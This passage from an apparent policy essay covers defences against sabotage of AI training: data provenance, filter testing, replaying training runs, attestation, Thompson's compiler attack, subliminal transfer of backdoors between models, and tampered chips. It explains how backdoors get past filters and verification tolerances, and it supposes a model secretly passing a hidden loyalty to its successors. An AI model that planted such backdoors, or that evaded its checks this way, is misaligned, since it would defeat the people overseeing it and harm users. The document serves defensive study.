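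Random samples are still useful against cruder sabotage. If someone poisoned 1% of the data to make the model worse, a sample of 1,000 documents would contain about ten poisoned ones.

### Following the data from arrival to training

The first control is to record the source of all incoming data. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and a timestamp. For data written by another model, they recommend recording which model wrote it, since that model could be compromised. The developer should also hash each file on arrival. If a dataset is only a list of addresses, a hash of the content made when the list was compiled would show whether the content had changed by the time of download.

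Banerjee and Aarne also want a log of every step in which software filters or transforms the data. To be useful to an inspector, each entry would need the hashes of the input and output, the version and settings of the program, and the name of whoever ran it. The output hash of one step should match the input hash of the next, so adding examples between steps would cause a mismatch. Most of these steps are ordinary programs that can be made to give the same result every time. An inspector could therefore rerun some of them and compare hashes, which is much easier than rerunning the training.

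Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to a dataset. With hashes and logs, the approver could see which examples somebody had added or removed, and where the new ones came from. In the supplier case, the second person would see several hundred new examples praising the same company and could object, though they might still approve them.

Developers can filter training data at several points, and they should keep what they remove so that investigators can check it for signs of a coordinated attack.

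When the final set is ready, the developer copies it to write-once storage, where data can be read but not overwritten. The developer can then hash every file and hash the list of those hashes, which gives one short fingerprint for the whole set. If the regulator receives this fingerprint before training starts, it can tell if anyone later substitutes a different set. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate places and rehashing them periodically, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them.

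At roughly four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens of text would take up about 400 terabytes, and storing that much is a minor expense for a company that can afford to train on it. The delay to researchers is probably a bigger obstacle than storage, because they change their datasets all the time and would have to log and justify each change.

This procedure also works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data while attempting tasks, so developers cannot freeze the full dataset in advance. They can freeze the tasks and the scoring programs, then add the model's attempts to a log whose entries nobody can edit. Inspectors would have to check those attempts during or after training.

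### Filters and how to test them

A filter has to be extremely accurate to stop a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. If it catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker can plant 250,000 and expect 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and find that the attacker would need to poison only about three tokens per million. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters would need to catch nearly everything.

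The calculation assumes that the filter misses documents at random and that 250 documents would be enough to poison a much larger model. The first assumption probably makes the filter look more effective than it is. Real filters tend to catch some kinds of material very well and others badly, so a high average catch rate is little evidence that a filter would stop an attacker who chose the material carefully. Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned data has passed filters whose designers knew about the attack.

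False alarms are the other difficulty. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 billion clean documents flags 10 million of them. The developer could discard them all without losing much, but people couldn't read them all. A filter strict enough to catch subtly poisoned documents might flag a tenth of the data, and discarding that much could make the model noticeably worse.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the data behind a known harmful behaviour could be easier to find than poison in general, because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. A regulator could require filters to search separately for each behaviour on that list, such as writing insecure code for government users.

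Graf and colleagues propose filtering training data by its provenance. A developer could remove comments from web pages or screen them separately from the main text, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. It could also compare copies of the same page from different dates and examine newly added comments more closely. These measures seem cheap enough to require now, though they wouldn't help against an attacker who owns the website.

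Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers also check whether a filter still works by planting samples it should catch. A small team outside the filtering group would write harmless imitations of poisoned documents, mix them into the incoming data and keep a secret list of their hashes. After the filter had run, the team would count how many it caught and use the list to remove the rest before training. If the filter caught 98 out of 100 last month and only 60 this month, an update may have broken it or somebody may have sabotaged it.

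The number of samples limits what the team can conclude from the test. A filter that misses 3% of such documents still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100. To show with similar confidence that the filter misses no more than 0.1%, the team would need to test about 3,000 samples without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of poison tested, so the team has to keep adding new ones.

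The filters also need protection from the staff who work on them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to approve updates and dividing knowledge of the filters between teams, so that no insider understands all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge of the whole system in a few people. A regulator would want at least one of its inspectors to have that knowledge too, even though each additional person who has it could leak it.

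### What a clean data record proves

If the logs are complete and the hashes match, an inspector can be nearly certain that nobody has altered the final dataset since the developer froze it. This holds only if the developer computed the hashes honestly, which is a good reason to have an outsider compute some of them. The inspector can also trace each document to its recorded source and see who handled it on the way. For internal post-training data, this is fairly strong protection against a lone employee, who would have to get a harmful change approved under their own name or leave a visible gap in the record.

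For public web data, the record is much weaker evidence of integrity, because it can show where and when a page was collected but not why its author wrote it. Bought data falls in between, depending on how far back the seller's own records go and whether anyone has checked them. In all three cases, any poison present when the developer froze the data will stay there.

The frozen copy can help investigators if a model later behaves suspiciously. They can search the exact data that the developer approved, find other documents from the same source and identify other models that used them. Without the copy, they might have to guess what the model had learned from.

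A clean record also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that data. A company could show inspectors a clean dataset and use a different one.

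## Verifying that the model came from the declared training run

To check whether a developer trained on the approved data, an inspector could repeat the whole training run and compare the resulting weights. Doing this often would be impractical. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government would have to use as much computing power on audits as all AI developers combined.

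Most proposals therefore require the developer to record the run in a form it can't change later. Inspectors then replay parts of the run, and if the results match the record, they gain some confidence in the rest. They also need to check separately that the weights people are using came from this run.

### Recording the run

Before training starts, the developer sends hashes of the training code and settings to the regulator, along with the fingerprint of the dataset. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It binds the developer to those files without revealing them, so the data can stay secret until an inspector needs to see some of it.

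The record also has to fix the order of the data, because the same documents in a different order produce different weights. A dishonest developer could exploit the freedom to choose the order or the starting weights, so Choi and colleagues propose taking that choice away. Training code uses a random seed, a number from which it generates all its "random" choices, and they would calculate the seed from the data:

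s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would change the seed and therefore both of these, which makes it very hard to train on one dataset and then find another that fits the same record.

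During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, signs its hash and immediately sends the signed hash to the regulator. The checkpoint needs to include the state of the optimiser, the part of the training code that sets how far to move each weight, because a replay can't continue correctly without it. If the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints over a 100-day run, they divide it into segments of 2.4 hours. At 10 terabytes each, the checkpoints take up 10 petabytes, about 25 times as much as the 400 terabytes of text in the earlier example. Storing them is a significant expense, but a small one compared with the cost of the chips.

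Many runs start from an earlier model instead of random weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) would require a verified record for the earlier model too, and for any models it came from.

### Replaying segments

The inspector picks segments only after the regulator has all the hashes. For each one, the inspector loads the starting checkpoint, takes the documents that the seed assigns to that segment, and checks both against the recorded hashes. The inspector then runs the committed code and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Each segment must start from the exact weights the previous one ended with, so editing the weights between two steps would make some segment fail its replay.

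Jia and colleagues introduced this method as "proof of learning", to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. They tested it on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. When they replayed a single training step of ResNet-20, the weights differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they replayed the whole run, the difference was about 96% of that distance, almost as large as for an unrelated network. Inspectors therefore have to replay short segments. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below the distance between unrelated networks.

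Other researchers later found ways to forge such proofs. The original design also depended on the assumption that a forger would want to use less computing power than the real trainer had used, which is reasonable for a thief but not for a frontier developer hiding a sabotaged model. Choi and colleagues took on the harder problem of a developer who knows the true training record, has plenty of computing power and wants to present a false record.

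Choi and colleagues' main addition is a test that takes little compute and that inspectors can run on every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer says that the model trained on certain documents in segment 12, the advantage on those documents should jump at the twelfth checkpoint. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using 18 segments. Testing 1% of the documents in each segment would take about 1.3% of the original training compute, and it exposed invented checkpoints and even fairly small omissions of declared data. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters they examined, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

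The test can't find documents that the developer used but didn't declare, because the inspector has no copy of them to test. Undeclared data is the more likely form of sabotage, and finding it requires a replay.

### How many segments to replay

If someone has altered k of N segments, and inspectors replay n chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

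where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 segments and 100 replays, the inspectors would find a single altered segment 10% of the time, and at least one of ten altered segments about 65% of the time. To find a single alteration with 95% probability, they would have to replay 950 segments, which nearly doubles the computing needed for the run. Against ten altered segments, about 260 replays would be enough.

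A 10% chance of discovery might deter a company that would lose its licence, but probably not a foreign intelligence service whose agent can leave the country.

Inspectors can improve their odds by choosing some of the segments to replay rather than picking them all at random. Jia and colleagues suggest replaying the segments in which the weights changed most. Choi and colleagues found that a large undeclared addition to one segment caused a spike in the size of the weight change. Inspectors could also replay segments that fail Choi and colleagues' test, which takes little compute. Some replays should still be random, because a developer who knew the selection rule could plan around it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that inspectors also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

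Inspectors should replay all of the fine-tuning on fixed datasets. This fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the computing used in pre-training, and as few as ten bad examples in a thousand had a measurable effect in the *PoisonForge* experiments. Sampling makes sense for months of pre-training, but inspectors have little reason to accept a 10% chance of detection for a stage they could repeat in full.

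In the 100-day example, replaying 100 segments would occupy the developer's entire cluster for ten days, so a regulator would need about a tenth of the developer's computing power to keep pace with the run. On a cluster 1% as large as the developer's, the replays would take 1,000 days. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints much closer together, and that the inspector replay only a few of the shorter pieces between them. This reduces the computing power the regulator needs but brings back the sampling problem within each segment.

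The inspectors also need somewhere to work with secret data and weights. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" that both sides have examined, with no connection to the outside world. The developer brings in the files, the cluster checks them against the hashes and runs the replay, and only the result leaves. The cluster would hold complete copies of frontier models, possibly from several companies, so it would need at least as much protection from theft as the developers' own buildings.

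### Why a replay may not match

The sampling calculation assumes that a replay always reveals an altered segment. But replaying an unaltered segment can also produce slightly different weights, so inspectors have to distinguish these differences from ones caused by tampering.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. AI chips split sums of thousands of numbers among many small processors. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that chip models add in different orders because they differ in their number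 of processors and their memory delays. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow during training because each step builds on the last.

The usual answer is to accept a small mismatch. Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖) < ε

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W the recorded ending checkpoint, Ŵ the ending checkpoint from the replay, and ε the tolerance. If the regulator sets ε too low, honest developers fail the check. If it sets ε high enough to avoid this, a small deliberate change could pass as hardware noise.

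In experiments, Choi and colleagues could detect an undeclared addition equal to 5% of one segment's data when the added data came from a different source. That is about 0.3% of the whole run, more than a thousand times the share that Souly and colleagues needed to insert a backdoor with 250 documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address small additions of data, so it can't yet find inserted backdoors. They also acknowledge that it can miss very small edits to the weights. These gaps are serious because backdoors are a large part of what a regulator would be looking for.

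Exact replay would close most of these gaps. Suppose somebody scatters 250 undeclared documents at random through a run with 1,000 segments. They would land in about 220 segments, so an inspector who replayed 100 random segments would almost certainly hit at least one of those. If the replay is exact, a single extra document changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches and the inspector knows something is wrong. With a tolerance, one extra document among millions would probably go unnoticed in every segment. Exact replay also removes the argument over what ε should be.

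Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact replay across three types of Nvidia GPU, the chips most developers use for training. In their method, the developer calculates at a higher precision than the final weights need and rounds after each layer, which usually removes the differences between chips' results. Occasionally, two chips get results on either side of a rounding boundary and round in opposite directions, so the developer logs which way it rounded the close cases and the auditor rounds them the same way.

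This worked for full training of ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The prototype increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. For GPT-2, the logs took up about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. The auditor used very little of the logged data, because only about 20 to 25 roundings per step needed correcting. A dishonest developer would have some freedom in what it logged, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that it would have too little to plant a backdoor of its choice.

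The checkpoint hashes are also stored in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole run. If an auditor repeats the run and gets a different final hash, the two sides can work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then needs to rerun only one segment to decide who is right, which could help a regulator defend a penalty in court.

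The overhead of exact replay for a frontier model is hard to estimate. The figures are from 2024 and come from models thousands of times smaller, and Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training, in which many chips work on one model, to future work. Frontier developers also use low-precision arithmetic because it is much faster, so requiring higher precision might add far more overhead than the logging does.

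A regulator could instead replay the training run on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same division of work. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on one type of GPU. Three years earlier, Jia and colleagues found that their software's deterministic settings cut the error by less than half for ResNet-20, made no difference for ResNet-50, and slowed training considerably. Better software may explain the improvement, but both groups worked with small models. I expect a strict regime would need a large demonstration before it could make exact replay a condition of a licence.

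### Reinforcement learning

This verification works best when the training data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, much of the data is generated during training, so nobody can calculate a seed from it beforehand. Shavit leaves this problem open, as do Choi and colleagues.

A partial solution is to split the check in two. The developer already has to log the model's attempts as they happen, so an inspector can treat the log as a fixed dataset and replay the weight updates that followed. The inspector then samples the attempts and checks that the checkpoint in use at the time would have produced them. This second check is harder because a tiny numerical difference can change one word of an answer and everything after it. It would make more sense to feed the logged text back into the model and check whether each word's probability is close to the logged value. If the model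 used outside tools, such as a web search, the log also needs to include their responses.

This check would catch someone who added invented attempts to the log, at least if there were many of them. It has the same weakness as any check with a tolerance, and it matters more as developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a declared algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced a particular set of weights, while keeping the data and the weights secret. The inspector wouldn't need a trusted cluster or a tolerance, and wouldn't have to sample steps, because the proof covers all of them. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025)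 notes that the proof reveals the training process, which is often a trade secret too.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Most early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Kaizen, one of the more advanced, can prove the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, a simplified version of VGG-11. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that this takes Kaizen about 15 minutes per training step. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes and report that their own replay method took six seconds for the same task. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18,000 steps. Even at 15 minutes each, proving them one after another would take about 188 days, and that GPT-2 model is about 12 times larger than the simplified VGG-11.

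Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how the finished model scores on a test instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves what score those weights get on it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. For passages of 512 tokens, generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking it took under half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof.

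This is impressive progress, but the proof covers only the finished model, not its training. A model's score could be proven correct while a backdoor goes undetected because the test text doesn't contain its trigger. A regulator concerned with sabotage could use such a proof to test secret weights without seeing them, but replay remains the only practical way to check the training run.

| Proposal | What it checks | Largest model in the main tests | Reported cost |
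|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Replayed segments end close to the recorded weights | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Little extra storage, plus the replays |
| Choi and colleagues | The model trained on the declared data in the declared order | GPT-2, 124 million | 1.3% of training compute, plus the replays |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A replay gives exactly the recorded weights | GPT-2, 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus the audit |
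| Kaizen | Every step followed the declared algorithm | A simplified VGG-11, 10 million | 15 or 22 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished weights get a certain score | 13 billion | 131 seconds per proof for the main operations |

A model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times larger than the GPT-2 models in the table.

### Evidence from the chips

So far, the developer has supplied all the records. Shavit's scheme adds a source of records that the developer doesn't fully control. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would hash the part of the model in the chip's memory and store the hash. The developer would later have to produce a training record that accounts for every stored hash.

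Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a run used a share q of a developer's chips, and each of those had a probability v of having stored at least one hash, examining n chips would expose the run with probability

P = 1 − (1 − qv)ⁿ

One training run in Shavit's figures would occupy about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. For an owner of 100,000 chips, that is about 4% of the total (q). If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average and inspectors come monthly, a chip used in the run has about a 95% chance (v) of storing at least one hash between inspections. Examining five chips a month, or 60 over the year, would then give a 90% chance of finding the run.

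The scheme is an untested design. It also has trouble distinguishing AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. Shavit developed it partly for agreements between rival states, where the aim is to detect undeclared training. A regulator checking one declared model for sabotage has an easier task, because an undeclared second model harms users only if someone substitutes it for the approved one.

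### From verified weights to the model in use

To prevent such a swap, the regulator has to verify that the model served to users came from the final checkpoint. The two usually have different hashes, because developers convert a model before deploying it, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs faster. The regulator therefore needs the conversion to be a declared program that gives the same result every time. Converting the model takes much less time than training it, so an inspector can rerun the whole conversion and approve the hash of the result. The approval should also cover the serving software and the system prompt, which aren't included in the hash of the weights.

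Attestation provides evidence of what a remote machine is running. A chip in the machine holds a secret key and measures the software as the machine starts. Approved software hashes the weights as it loads them. When an inspector sends a fresh random number, the chip signs a statement containing that number and the measurements, so the operator can't reuse an old statement. If the hashes match the approved ones, the machine has loaded the approved model. The inspector should repeat the request at intervals, because somebody could change the weights after the machine starts.

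The signature can be trusted only if the chip is secure. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat the chip's protections, and a company running its own data centre has that access. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the key from even one GPU could destroy the guarantee. Most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector could find, so Shavit would combine attestation with tamper-evident packaging and inspections of randomly chosen chips. This is fairly strong protection against a remote intruder or a lone engineer, but the inspections probably matter more than the signatures when the threat is the company that owns the data centre.

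Inspectors can also check the answers that users receive. They could record a sample of real conversations, run the same text through the approved weights on their own machines, and compare the probability of each word. This would clearly reveal a completely different model, but it might miss a very small change to the weights. A model swapped in for one customer would also go undetected unless the sample included that customer. Cryptographic proofs could remove the tolerance for small differences here too, but they take a minute or two for a few hundred words, so they would suit occasional checks better than everyday use.

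### A faithful run can still produce a sabotaged model

The regulator could be almost certain that the declared data, code and settings produced the model in use if the replays are exact, the inspectors repeat every segment, each server runs the approved weights, and the tools for replaying and measuring are sound. In that case, an insider couldn't have edited the weights in storage, and the company couldn't have shown inspectors one dataset while training on another.

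But the declared process may be harmful. If a colleague approves the employee's few hundred examples in the supplier case, the examples become part of the frozen dataset and its hash. The replay then trains on them and produces the same weights, with the same preference for the supplier, and the inspector records a perfect match. The same would happen with poisoned web pages that the developer had recorded honestly, or with a scoring program that staff had written, on an executive's orders, to reward loyalty to him. Someone still has to read the code, check the data and examine the finished model.

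## Sabotage inherited from earlier models, software and chips

Reviewers can't be sure what training code will do just by reading it, because a compiler, itself a program, first translates it into the instructions that the machine runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that someone could sabotage a compiler and leave no trace in any code that a reviewer would normally look at. AI models now pose the same problem, because developers use them to build other models.

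### Thompson's compiler

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the source code of the next. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made two changes to its C compiler. The first made the compiler add a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program, so that he could log in as any user. Because a reviewer would have spotted this change in the compiler's source code, the second made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler.

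Thompson needed to compile this version only once. He could then put the clean source code back, and anyone who compiled it with the installed compiler would get another sabotaged compiler. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", which would rule out nearly all software. He added that such sabotage would be harder to detect at lower levels, and almost impossible to detect in microcode, the instructions built into a processor.

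One partial defense is the reproducible build, a way of compiling software that gives the same file every time. Several outsiders can compile the published source code and compare hashes, which would reveal tampering on one company's build machine. But this works only if at least one of them has clean tools. If they all downloaded the same sabotaged compiler, they would all get the same sabotaged file, and the hashes would match.

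Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, removes the need to trust the suspect compiler by bringing in a second one. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test is

B = T(s)
C = B(s)
Does C = A?

Here T(s) is the program that T produces from s. B will usually differ from A, because the two compilers translate the same code differently. But B should behave as s specifies, so when it compiles s it should produce the same file that an unsabotaged A would produce. If A contains a self-copying change that isn't in s, C won't contain it and the files won't match.

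Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and one that had been deliberately sabotaged. The test works only if compilation gives the same result every time and T does not contain the same sabotage as A. T can be slow or old, which makes a suitable one easier to find. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

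A strict regime could require this test for the compilers that developers use in training. The test would take very little computing compared with a training run. The main obstacle is that chipmakers don't publish the source code for some of their chips' translation software, so a regulator would need the legal power to obtain it.

### When models build models

Models now write synthetic training data, filter pre-training data, label which answers are better and judge other models' outputs, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Models also write much of AI developers' software. By Anthropic's own count, Claude writes over 80% of the company's code, but that figure doesn't show how closely people read the code before using it.

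Each job gives a sabotaged model a different way to influence its successor.

| Job of the earlier model | Possible harm to the successor | A check on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A flaw in the training or logging software | Tests, and review by people and an unrelated model |
| Generating data | Examples that carry hidden behaviour | A record of which model wrote them, and limits on their use |
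| Grading answers | Slightly higher marks for favoured answers | A second grader for a sample |
| Filtering data | Harmful documents left in the training set | Planted samples, and a second filter |

A replay of the training run would simply reproduce any of these harms.

Wheeler's method doesn't transfer directly to models. If a trusted model generated the training data in place of the suspect model, it would produce different text, and the successor would have different weights even if neither model was sabotaged. The regulator therefore couldn't check for an exact match. It can still compare smaller pieces of work, for example by running two filters on the same documents and having people read those on which the filters disagree.

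### What passes through unrelated data

Checking generated data is harder than checking code, because a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Feng and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't just numbers in the requested format. They then trained a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and it often acquired the same preference.

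The teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the bases differed, for example between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen, a Chinese model. The original explanation is that models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other respects.

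Much of the early work used arbitrary preferences that a simple instruction could also produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could pass from one model to another through numbers. They trained teacher models to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name, and then trained student models on the teachers' number lists. The students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on other prompts. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

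These experiments mostly trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than its finished text. The backdoor also passed through finished text, but this took 50 times as many lists and the effect was weaker. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim it is common in commercial training.

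Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

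Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. After adjusting the size of the training steps for each method, they found that full fine-tuning could transfer a preference too, though it needed far more data. With 25,800 number lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA adapter. The effect is therefore probably not just an artifact of LoRA. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its original weights made transfer stronger, so a regulator shouldn't assume that keeping the weight changes small prevents it. The dependence on context is still a good reason to expect uneven results.

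### Transfer between different models

Whether sabotage can pass to a model with different starting weights matters a lot for the next generation of models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between Qwen and OLMo, an open American model, in either direction, and concluded that none did. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that a teacher model's improved ability to count letters didn't pass from Qwen to a model from another family.

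In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. They trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose lists came from a teacher without the preference. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small research models, with one comparison to OLMo.

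| Relationship between teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

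The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student models worse at predicting text, so transfer might be weaker in practice.

Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when students trained on a teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including some between two generations of Qwen. This was partly because the probabilities included those for animal names, even though the training text contained none. Removing the probabilities for these names sharply reduced the effect in the smaller set of pairings where the researchers tried it. An inspector could remove the relevant probabilities only if they already knew which trait to look for.

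Ordinary text may also pass a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues report that Draganov and colleagues did this with filtered answers to everyday questions. Later researchers attributed the result to faint traces of the preference in the answers, which people and models could often find by reading them, so better filters might help in this case.

For a regulator, the biggest difference is between updating a model and replacing it. A developer that post-trains a new version of the same base model on data from the old version meets the condition for strong transfer. A newly pre-trained model has different starting weights, which should weaken the effect but might not remove it. The strictest rules should therefore apply to data that a model generates for its own later versions, and to training on another model's output probabilities. Records should show which models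 wrote and filtered each piece of data, graded answers and wrote code, so that investigators can find the descendants of any model found to be sabotaged.

Developers can train a safety classifier, a model that looks for harmful inputs or outputs, from the same base as the model it checks, so a backdoor in the base could reach both. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists as a research question whether backdoors survive this training. Until this is known, a regulator could require at least one classifier trained from an unrelated base.

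### Whether inherited sabotage would fade

In the French experiment, the students showed the backdoor about a quarter as often as their teachers. If each later generation lost the same proportion, the rate would fall from 23.5% to about 6% and then 1.4%. This is only an illustration, since the experiment covered one generation and the proportion would depend on the training method, but it suggests that accidental transfer alone might disappear after a few generations.

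Thompson's compiler doesn't lose anything in this way, because it inserts the whole change again each time. A model with a broad secret loyalty could in principle do something similar by choosing data and writing code that gave its successor the same loyalty. There is no public evidence that a model has done this, and doing it would take much more skill than passing on a preference for owls. The risk grows as developers let models do more of the research with less supervision, and a sabotaged model might behave normally until it had a chance to pass on its loyalty.

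### Sabotaged chips

Chips also depend on earlier tools. Engineers describe a new chip in a specialised programming language, and design software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors. Sabotaged design software could add a circuit that isn't in the engineers' description, just as Thompson's compiler added a password. Engineers also buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies that they often can't fully examine.

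The factory could alter the layout before it prints the chips. Once a chip is finished, anyone who can change the firmware (the built-in software that runs when a device starts) could change how the chip behaves. Firmware is probably the easiest target because an attacker doesn't need access to a factory and may not need physical access to the device.

A chip that gave a model a particular secret loyalty would be very hard to design, because the hidden circuit would have to recognise the right calculations in a training program written years after the chip's design was final. Causing random errors would be easier, but this would mostly make the model worse, and engineers might notice. A more realistic danger is that a sabotaged chip would let an intruder in or sign false attestations.

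Inspectors can compare a device's firmware with the version the manufacturer approved. They should read the firmware with separate equipment where possible, because sabotaged firmware could return a copy of the approved version instead of its own code. X-rays can show whether a circuit board has extra components. To check a chip, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the images with the design files. This destroys the chip, and at the scale of the newest transistors it is slow and may miss subtle changes.

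The number of chips the laboratory needs to dissect depends on where the tampering happened. A change to the factory's printing templates affects every chip made from them, so a handful of samples should be enough if the change is visible. Someone who intercepts a shipment might alter only a few chips. If 1% of the chips were altered, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Those samples would cost $9 million at an assumed $30,000 each, before any laboratory work. If only ten chips in 100,000 were altered, 300 samples would have about a 3% chance of including one. Sealed shipments and controlled deliveries are a better defence against that kind of attack.

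Even a perfect match shows only that the chip follows its design files, but the design itself could be sabotaged. Inspectors can reduce this doubt by replaying parts of a training run on chips from another manufacturer, much as Wheeler uses a second compiler. Nvidia designed all three types of chip that Srivastava and colleagues used in their exact replays, so they might share a flaw. Chips from a competitor would be more independent, though developers would have to adapt their software and might have to accept small numerical differences again.

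### Finding something to trust

All these checks need an unsabotaged starting point. One option is an earlier model that developers finished before anyone could have sabotaged it in the way the regulator fears. It could filter data, grade answers and review code for its successors. An old model is cheap to run, but it would miss problems that only a more capable model could understand, so developers would have to slow down or pay people to do more of the checking.

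How old a model must be to count as safe depends on the kind of sabotage. Even quite old models could contain a narrow backdoor, but today's models are less likely to have a broad secret loyalty, so they are better suited to checking their successors for one. Regulators should therefore require developers to preserve current models, with hashes and training records, because nobody can create a model from this period later. Using them this way still requires assuming that secret capabilities weren't far ahead of public ones and that nobody has altered the stored copy.

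Before training begins, a developer could also have a competitor's model, from an independent lineage, review the code and data that its own model produced. Competitors would have to show each other's models some of their most valuable secrets, so the reviewing model would probably have to run inside the secure network of the developer whose work it reviews. Given what Tang and colleagues found, the two companies should exchange text rather than probabilities.

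The arrangement works only if the same attacker hasn't reached both lineages. Suppose each has a probability p of being compromised on its own, and there is also a probability c that something they share compromises both. The probability that both are compromised is

c + (1 − c)p²

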